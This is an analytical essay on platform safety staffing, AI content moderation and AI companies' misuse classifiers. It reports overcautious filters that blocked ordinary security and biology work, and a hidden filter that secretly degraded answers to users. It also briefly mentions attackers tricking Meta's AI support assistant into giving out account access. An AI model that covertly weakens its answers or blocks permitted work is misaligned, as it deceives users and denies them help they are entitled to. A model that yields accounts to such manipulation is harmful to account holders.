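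In a case from May 2025, Meta's staff had little doubt about the abuse. They found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team instead proposed closing a small group of accounts whose ads, according to human reviewers, were overwhelmingly banned ones. These accounted for $2.8 million of the monthly total, and the team still wanted to check that colleagues responsible for growth had no objection.

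Doubt about who was abusive can't explain that hesitation, because under the formula a company that is nearly certain of abuse hesitates only if L is smaller than r or barely larger. Staff also expected the advertisers to come back through other accounts, so closing these accounts would have prevented little harm. Stone said that the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, told Lazarus that a platform can measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and drop the worst agencies. That would make agencies more careful about whom they bring in, but Meta would also lose the dropped agencies' legitimate business.

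### Since the leak

Stone's main evidence of progress was that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Platformer was wary of this measure because Meta's staff had estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid scam reports. That estimate covered reports about messages rather than ads, but people who get no response to one kind of report may stop sending any. Still, Meta was already ignoring reports in 2023, so this could explain the whole fall only if many more users had given up on reporting during those 18 months.

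Meta has since promised more checks on advertisers' identities. In March 2026 it told The Record that verified advertisers should supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%.

The leak has also led to lawsuits. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Meta rejected its allegations. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026 (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*), and Santa Clara County sued in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The public authorities' complaints draw on the Reuters stories, so they add little independent confirmation of what Meta did.

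The European Commission had more evidence, including complaints from national regulators and Meta's answers to its requests for information. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, it provisionally concluded that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken effective measures against it. For example, the Commission said that Meta had not adapted its systems to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

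## How platforms hired, cut and outsourced safety staff

The China team that Meta disbanded in late 2024 was a small part of a safety workforce the company had spent eight years building. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, expanded its safety work after the 2016 US presidential election, when critics blamed it for spreading false stories and foreign propaganda. Other platforms also expanded their safety work. Most have since cut safety staff, and much of what we know about the numbers comes from companies defending themselves.

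### Facebook's 40,000

In September 2021, Facebook announced in *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) that 40,000 people were working on safety and security, and that it had spent more than $13 billion on this since 2016. Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021) puts the number of people five years earlier at 10,000. Facebook had also put safety specialists inside its product teams and set up an "Integrity Review" to anticipate how people might abuse a new product.

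Facebook published these figures days after the Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to show that the company had failed to fix harms its own researchers had found. The headcount includes outside contractors who moderate content, according to Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*.

A later Meta page, citing a 2023 report, still lists "around 40,000" people working on safety and security, and says spending had reached $20 billion. In October 2024 a Meta official told Canada's parliament that the company had 40,000 people in this area and had invested "more than $50 billion" (openparliament.ca, 2024). That would mean Meta had spent more in a year or two than in the previous seven years, so the official probably misspoke or was using a much wider definition.

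The headcount is stranger, because Meta laid off 21,000 people between the first of these statements and the last. Contractors may have replaced the safety staff who left, or Meta may have kept using a round number. Either way, the figure is weak evidence of what happened to its safety staff in those years.

### Twitter's cuts after October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, having promised fewer restrictions on what people could post. Most of the company's employees soon left, through layoffs or resignations. The best figures on its safety staff come from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which sent the company a legal notice in June 2023 demanding them. X, as Twitter became that July, at first left out some of the required information, and eSafety ruled that it had not complied. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) sets out what X eventually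 disclosed:

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators on Twitter's own payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust and safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Twitter cut the engineers who built its safety tools far more deeply than the contractors who reviewed content, so the headline figure of a 30% cut in safety staff does not show most of what changed. Engineers cost more than contractors, and a platform can lose them without an immediate backlog because existing filters keep running for a while after the people who maintain them leave.

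X also told eSafety that its median time to respond to user reports of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. Delays matter more for direct messages because the company did not automatically detect hate in them and relied entirely on user reports.

Staff cuts are an obvious explanation for the delays, but some of the delay might have occurred even with the original staff, because reports also increased. X counted about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before Twitter's purchase and 830,000 in the seven months after it, so the daily average rose by about 23%.

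Twitter also disbanded the council of outside experts that advised it on safety and let banned users return. X reported reinstating 6,103 accounts, which eSafety took to be the Australian ones. Twitter had suspended 194 of these for hateful conduct, and it gave none of the returning accounts extra scrutiny.

### Hate speech and bots on X

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) tracked hate speech in English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. During short random intervals each day, they collected posts containing terms common in hate speech, then used software to keep those that were toxic but not sexually explicit. When they read 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were clearly harmful. The number of hateful posts per week was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform than before, while posting in general rose by 8%.

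Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, compared with 4% for ordinary posts. Likes are only a proxy for views, though the researchers found that the two were strongly correlated. The increase is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that fewer people were seeing hate. X told eSafety that posts it labels as hateful get 81% less reach. That may be true, but it doesn't cover the hateful posts that X fails to label.

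Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots". Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that behaved suspiciously alike and found no significant change in how much those accounts posted. Randomly chosen accounts looked slightly more like bots than before, and posts promoting cryptocurrency surged. Musk wanted to get rid of the bots, so these results are some evidence that X had become less able to enforce its rules as well as less willing.

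An earlier study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), found increases in both hate speech and bot-like behaviour soon after the purchase. The longer study shows that the rise in hate lasted until at least May 2023. However, neither it nor eSafety's figures can isolate the effect of cutting staff, and Hickey and colleagues make no causal claim. The rise in hate began just before Musk took over, when the safety team was still in place. Twitter then changed its owner, rules and staff within weeks, while reinstating banned users and losing others to Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky. People who wanted to post slurs may also have taken Musk's arrival as permission.

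### The layoffs of 2023

Other companies soon made cuts too. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* reports more than 40,000 layoffs across Meta, X and Google. That figure covers all kinds of jobs, and technology companies were shrinking generally at the time, so it doesn't show that they singled out safety staff. But there are signs that safety work suffered disproportionately. The Center reports that Meta's layoffs had an "outsized effect" on its trust and safety work, and that Google cut a third of the employees in a unit working on misinformation and toxicity. It also cites the campaign group Free Press, which counted 17 policies against hate, harassment and misinformation that Meta, X and YouTube dropped in the year to November 2023.

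Platformer attributes the retreat partly to politics. Republicans in Congress attacked the companies for discussing content removals with the Biden administration, and platforms came under growing pressure to stop removing false claims about Covid and vaccines. Platformer also argues that Musk's example encouraged Mark Zuckerberg to make similar but more cautious changes at Meta. In the ban threshold, L is the loss a company expects from leaving abusers alone, and Musk had in effect tested it. X lost many advertisers but stayed online with a fifth of its safety engineers. Other executives may have concluded that they had been overestimating L, which would fit the timing, though this is a guess about their reasoning.

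The cuts didn't affect all safety work equally. Staff at the 2025 trust and safety conference told Platformer that their jobs had mostly stayed the same, and that new laws had forced their companies to address child safety. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderator numbers. Platformer complains that the act also helped turn an idealistic profession into a compliance department, which may be true, but compliance work is harder to cut.

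### Meta's change of rules in January 2025

In January 2025, after Donald Trump's re-election, Meta said it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It relaxed some of its rules on hate speech and refocused its automatic searches on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Mark Zuckerberg called the election a "cultural tipping point". An NPR report carried by WYSU (2025) describes the change as one of his efforts to win Trump's favour.

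Meta's explanation was that it had been removing too much content. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while the amount of violating content stayed largely the same for most problem areas. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said mistakes were down by more than 75% by August.

The digital rights group SMEX objects that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. If it stops looking for minor offences and removes only 500, 100 of them wrongly, it has halved its mistakes without becoming more accurate.

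Later in 2025 Meta began publishing a more useful measure, precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also describes its error rate as less than 0.1% of everything people post, which is much lower because most posts never come close to breaking a rule. People whose posts Meta has deleted will care more about precision. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta removed more than 20 million posts for violent and graphic content alone. If one in ten of those removals was a mistake, Meta wrongly deleted about two million posts.

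So Meta's complaint about its own moderation had merit, and probably had more before the change. However, precision only measures mistakes under Meta's own rules. Error rates can't show whether the earlier rules themselves prohibited too much lawful speech, as critics also believed.

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that after the change, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this to more people sharing such content and to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. The figure reached 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter, then fell to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth, more than double the level a year earlier. Meta attributed most of the later increases in harmful content to changes in how it measured them. That may be right, but it means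 outsiders can't tell how much the true level rose.

Meta also planned for AI to take over much of the work of employees who assessed product updates for risks, including risks to young people, before release, according to documents that NPR obtained in 2025. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, accepted that automation could improve some of this work. But he warned that if Meta pushed it too far, "the quality of review and the outcomes are going to suffer" (Fortune, 2025).

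### TikTok and Meta replace moderators with AI

TikTok has cut moderators in several rounds. In February 2025 it laid off dozens from a trust and safety team of 40,000, according to press reports summarised in the OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation*. That August it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, reports that in July 2026 TikTok revealed plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety. TikTok has also made several rounds of cuts in Singapore.

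These numbers are small beside 40,000, if that total was accurate. The Dublin cuts come to less than 1% of it. AI may not have taken over all the work, either. TikTok cited "the latest technological innovations" in Dublin, but it also mentioned business partnerships, which could mean outsourcing. The journalist Dan Israel (2026) found in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the platforms were relocating some of the work as they laid off moderators in Ireland and Spain.

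TikTok defends the shift by saying that automated systems make more than 97% of its removals. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026. Even 3% of that is more than 5 million videos. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people catch material the algorithm misses, including child abuse and terrorist material. The 97% figure also excludes videos that both the software and the moderators missed, and it doesn't show how many removals were mistakes.

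Meta (2026) announced in March that "over the next few years" it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. It promised to do so only once the new systems consistently outperformed its existing methods, and to keep people in charge of the most serious decisions, such as appeals against closed accounts. It did not disclose how many jobs would be cut.

The schedule soon looked much faster. In June the Financial Times reported that AI was already handling half of content review tasks and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Although that headline refers to staff, the figures are shares of tasks. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the target applies only to some types of content.

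The Decoder also reports the newspaper's estimate that the change would save Meta billions of dollars a year. Insiders cited in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* believe Meta is making the change mainly to help pay for its enormous investments in AI. Meta denies this and says the new systems are better. Meta could have both motives, and savings that large would tempt a company even if moderation quality stayed the same.

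Staff other than moderators were also affected. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, summarises a Reuters investigation that found Meta's leaders had decided to cut team sizes by 60% because of AI, but Zuckerberg then changed his mind. In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were now moderating content. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that some of these teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff.

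### How outsourcing works

Meta wants to rely less on the outside vendors that have supplied many of its moderators. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture, a large consulting firm, as one of them. The platform writes the rules and pays the vendor, and the vendor employs the moderators who apply them. At Twitter, contractors made up 96% of moderators before Musk bought the company and 98% seven months later.

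A platform can't watch a vendor's staff directly, so it has reason to set targets. Suppose a contract requires 400 decisions a day with 95% accuracy, measured by whether the platform's auditors would have decided the same way. In an eight-hour shift, a moderator has 72 seconds for each item and can get 20 wrong. A former Facebook moderator quoted by RMIT said the job meant watching a disturbing video to the end to find exactly where it breaks a rule. A three-minute video would take the time allotted for two and a half decisions, so the moderator would have to hurry through other items. Fast guesses are most likely to be wrong on satire, slang and news footage, which need the most thought.

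Outsourcing also lets a company hire workers at the lower wages of poorer countries. In 2023, Time found that Kenyan contractors had earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content for an earlier ChatGPT model. At that rate, 1,000 full-time workers would together earn less than about $4 million a year. Companies have better reasons to use vendors, such as finding speakers of many languages or adding staff quickly during an election, but those don't require such low pay.

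Outsourcing puts some distance between platforms and the harm that moderation does to workers. RMIT reports that 140 former moderators at one consultancy were diagnosed with "severe" post-traumatic stress disorder. When outsourced moderators complain about their conditions, the platform can answer that it doesn't employ them. The platform then doesn't bear the harm itself, though a lawsuit can make it pay for some of it. In a 2020 US settlement, Meta agreed to provide its moderators with mental health counselling. It also lets reviewers blur images and remove the colour, although an Australian study has questioned how much this helps.

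Ending a contract is simpler for a platform than laying off its own employees. More than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs when Meta abruptly ended a major contract in February 2026. In Dublin, Meta's cuts put more than 1,000 jobs at risk, 720 of them at a contractor.

Platforms also buy detection software from vendors, and can drop it just as easily. Platformer reported that X stopped using a vendor that had helped it detect images of child sexual abuse, and that X said it would rely on its own technology. NBC later found hundreds of posts an hour on X advertising such material.

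### Whether AI moderates better

Meta justifies replacing these workers with results from its own tests. It told the Guardian that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. In earlier tests, announced in March, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages.

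These claims are plausible. Large language models can follow context that older classifiers could not, and the people they are compared with may have had about a minute for each decision. Meta's published precision also held up as AI took on more of the work. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which is about level with the previous autumn for Facebook and probably somewhat better for Instagram.

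Meta's employees describe something much worse. They told the Guardian that the AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The employees are anonymous, and they aren't neutral judges of a system that has just replaced their colleagues. But the two accounts could both be true, because the average error rate can fall while moderation gets worse for a minority of users. Suppose reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while AI gets 8% wrong in the major languages, which account for nine tenths of decisions, and 15% wrong in the rest. Switching to AI lowers the overall error rate to 8.7%, which is 13% fewer mistakes, but speakers of the smaller languages face 50% more.

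A faulty automated system can also affect every user at once, whereas a careless moderator damages only one queue. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In 2026 hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access. Bulk errors make appeals to a person more important, but employees told the Guardian that users now find it harder to get a bad decision fixed.

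Meta may also find it harder to notice its own errors, because it plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the moderation model doesn't recognise a new slur, it leaves the post up, and a similar model may then count that post as harmless. Human reviewers also have blind spots, but not all the same ones. The moderation models also learn from past human decisions, so Meta will need people to keep making new decisions as slang and scams change.

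Automation spares people from seeing the worst material, which is a benefit even if the error rate stays the same. It also makes each check cheaper. A platform could use the savings to examine reports it used to ignore, or it could keep the money. Liu and colleagues' model gives some reason to expect platforms to keep the money, because in the model a platform whose software is already accurate relaxes its standards when the software improves further.

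### The same workers at AI companies

AI companies rely on similar workers, often through the same vendors. People usually have to label examples of abuse before a classifier can recognise it, and the Kenyan contractors did this for ChatGPT. Other workers test the finished safeguards. One who did this for Meta described spending "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile". The Dublin contractor that was cutting 720 jobs did both content moderation and AI training.

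Outsourcing suits AI companies even better than social networks, because a social network needs moderators for as long as people keep posting, while a company training a classifier can buy a large batch of labels and then end the contract. Demand is moving away from basic labelling. RMIT cites the Economist's observation that job advertisements for annotators with PhDs are now "fairly common". Specialists are harder to replace than people who sort images, so they may be able to insist on better conditions.

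Comparing the safety staff of AI companies with those of platforms would require figures like the ones eSafety obtained from X, which separate engineers from moderators and employees from contractors. The enforcement figures that AI companies publish don't include this breakdown. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many people did the work or whether staffing kept up with growth in use.

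Facebook's 40,000 safety staff are a poor benchmark for a chatbot company, which has no public feed to monitor and so should need far fewer moderators. A chatbot company depends more on the engineers who update its classifiers when someone finds a way around them. Twitter cut that group by 80%. An AI company that did the same could lose much of its protection even if it kept all its contractors.

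## Filters that block requests to AI models

The engineers who maintain an AI company's classifiers mostly try to stop misuse before the user gets an answer. If a request or its answer scores above the company's cutoff, the filter blocks the request, stops the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. A weaker model may still solve the problem of a legitimate user who would otherwise get no answer, so a company that can fall back on one can set a lower cutoff with less harm to such users.

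Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trains such a filter. Staff write a list of rules, called a constitution, which might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many allowed and forbidden requests and answers, in various languages and styles, and the company trains the classifier on them. Claude writes each example to fit a known category, so nobody has to label it afterwards. The training data also includes harmless requests from a contractor, to reduce false positives.

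### What Anthropic's filters cost

Anthropic's first prototype filter refused so many harmless requests and used so much computing power that the company doubted it would be practical. An improved version, announced in February 2025, still increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which is too few to rule out chance.

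Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter's 2026 successor would add about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4.0. The successor refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a company spent $1 billion a year running its models, the older filter would add $237 million and the newer one about $10 million.

Most of the saving comes from reserving thorough checks for suspicious exchanges. Anthropic had found that a classifier works better when it examines the request and answer together, but this raised computing costs by 50%. The new system therefore starts with a probe, a check that takes very little extra computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made while answering. Only exchanges that the probe flags go to the classifier. If running the classifier costs half as much as producing the answer,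 checking every exchange would add 50% to the company's costs, while checking only the most suspicious 2% would add 1%.

The probe can also wrongly flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because it sends a suspicious exchange for a second check rather than refusing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a total 40-fold saving in computation compared with running the thorough classifier on every exchange.

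A company may buy a filter once it becomes cheaper, even if its attitude to outsiders stays the same. If it expects the filter to save it $50 million in fines and lost customers, it would reject it at $237 million but buy it at $10 million.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

As with account bans, even an accurate filter mostly blocks legitimate requests when abuse is rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

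Catching the five harmful requests that the filter misses would barely change the ratio of legitimate to harmful requests it blocks. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% would halve that ratio, but the filter would still block about 50 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

The filter in the example is still worthwhile under the ban threshold formula if a harmful request costs the company at least 105 times as much as a wrongly blocked one. If a mistaken block costs 10 cents in lost goodwill, the threshold is about $10.50 per harmful request. A filter against biological weapons could easily meet that test if the company expects to bear even a small part of the damage, but a filter against mildly rude text probably couldn't.

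An average false positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If 1% of requests are about biology and all the false positives fall on them, a rate of 0.05% across all requests means that 5% of biology requests are wrongly blocked. Some biologists would be blocked every day.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader filters than it had used before. In April it had kept an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced that Fable 5's filters would cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Users would see a notice whenever a filter passed their request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule at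 the same launch.

Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch, and the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked.

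Anthropic chose to launch with overly broad filters rather than wait for more precise ones, which it said would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The choice was probably also good for revenue. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month, and overly broad filters would drive away customers worth 5% of that. Launching with the filters would cost $5 million a month, while waiting two months would cost $200 million. So a company that launches with a strict filter isn't necessarily sacrificing money for safety, since the filter may allow it to start selling.

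Legitimate users bear much of the burden. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", SC Media reported. Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that even asking for secure code triggered the filters. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the launch exciting but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

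Anthropic reduced false positives for some customers by offering Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some filters removed, to vetted security organisations. It planned similar access for selected biologists. Such access helps the people whom false positives hurt most, but a student or a small security firm may find it hard to get vetted.

### The hidden filter

The complaints that made Anthropic back down were about a fourth filter, which limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic disclosed this filter in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, but didn't mention it in the launch announcement.

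Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the passage. Fable 5 would answer the request less effectively, without notifying the user or handing the request to another model. Anthropic's system might, for example, change the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal workings. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

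Researchers objected within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics, including safety experts usually sympathetic to the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

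Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and developers who reached the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company kept the restriction itself, partly to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

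The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. This is probably because a visible notice also helps the people Anthropic wants to stop learn what triggers the filter, so the filter may have to cover more requests to remain effective. A hidden filter can be narrower and produce fewer false positives, but each one does more damage.

If a filter visibly blocks an engineer who asks for help with a slow training program, she loses a minute and tries another tool. If it secretly weakens the answer instead, she may spend a week looking for a fault in her own work. She also can't report the filter's mistake, so Anthropic doesn't learn of it.

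A hidden filter also affects people whose answers it doesn't change. If 1,000 engineers use the model and the filter weakens answers for ten of them, all 1,000 have reason to check their results. The 0.03% estimate doesn't account for this extra checking. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work. He later praised Anthropic's quick change but thought it didn't fully repair the damage.

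The hidden filter is also weak evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to protect outsiders, because the company had a commercial reason to adopt it. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and a filter that slows competitors could make the company money. Anthropic may well still have believed its safety argument.

### Stricter on code, looser on biology

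On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report describing a weakness in Fable 5's filters. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic argued that the weakness had exposed only routine defensive work that less capable models could also do. It still trained a stricter classifier, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government's action had shown that a missed request could cost Anthropic almost three weeks of sales of its best public model, a larger loss than a programmer blocked by mistake could cause. This risk raises L, the company's expected loss from misuse, and so justifies blocking on weaker suspicion.

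The biology filter, by contrast, became less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Staff had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret a lab result or understand their symptoms.

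If the test requests were typical, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for questions Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. The original filter was crude and the company could improve it with more work, so some of the false positives came from the rush to launch rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and use.

Some conflict between safety and legitimate use remains, because growing a dangerous pathogen can be a step towards either a vaccine or a weapon, and a classifier may receive the same question in both cases. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research because it still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. To serve these researchers, the company needs to know who is asking, and it has since introduced a verification programme that gives life science professionals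 more permissive filters.

### Eleven months without biology filters

A week after loosening the biology filter, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered contractors who chatted with its models to provide feedback for training. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, many with inadequate screening, had vetted the contractors.

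A setting for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so staff had no record that would have alerted them to the problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz is more troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many conversations they affect than by the mistake itself.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search everything the contractors and its own teams had written on these platforms. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

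Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The search supports this conclusion, although a model can miss a carefully disguised request. The 62 transcripts amount to about one for every two million exchanges. If harmful requests were that rare among ordinary users, the filter in the invented example would block more than 2,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one. But contractors with assigned tasks probably misuse a model less often than the public does.

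Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. These admissions were damaging for a company that markets itself on safety, but Anthropic said it hoped disclosure would prompt other developers to look for similar gaps.

When the hidden filter made Fable 5 give some researchers too little help, they complained within hours and Anthropic changed course in a day. The biology filters, by contrast, were off for eleven months, and contractors had nothing to complain about. A company that relies on complaints will tend to correct excessive blocking much faster than missing protection. To find missing protection, it has to pay people to keep testing whether its filters are running.

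### Comparing filters between companies

Published error rates are difficult to compare even within one company. Anthropic's figures count different things:

| Filter | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | Extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations |
| Their 2026 successor | 0.05% | Harmless requests refused during a month of use |
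| Fable 5's visible filters at launch | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback, including justified ones |
| Fable 5's hidden filter | About 0.03% | Estimated share of traffic affected |

The figure for Fable 5's visible filters is about a hundred times the 0.05% above it, but it is per session, and a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions would include one. Fallbacks probably cluster in sessions about biology or security, which would make the rate across all requests higher than 0.25%.

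Any comparison with OpenAI, Google or xAI has the same problem, because a low refusal rate, like Meta's falling error count, may only mean that a filter checks for fewer things. A fair comparison would need the share of harmless requests blocked, the share of harmful ones missed and the extra computing power used, all measured on similar traffic.

AI companies can also be compared by how much they disclose about their failures. The Next Web judged in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. Companies that disclose their failures can therefore look worse than companies that don't. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. A company organised that way can still run filters, but it may have nobody whose job is to count the filters' mistakes.

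### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. He separately announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that this delay was not a response to any specific incident.

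Anthropic's pause in November is better evidence that it is willing to pay for safeguards than Fable 5's broad filters were. The filters let it start selling a model sooner in June, while the pause postponed some launches, which Amodei called costly. Anthropic may have postponed them because even very broad filters would have missed too many harmful requests. Blocking more harmless requests helps only if the classifier can still recognise the harmful ones, and each missed request is more dangerous when the model is more capable.

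In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The pause fits that description, but how much Anthropic gives up depends on how long the pause lasts and what competitors release in the meantime. Anthropic decides when its own classifiers are good enough, so a delay that hurts its business could tempt it to lower the standard.

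Other companies have delayed models over similar risks. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. If several leading companies wait at once, each loses fewer customers than if it waited alone.

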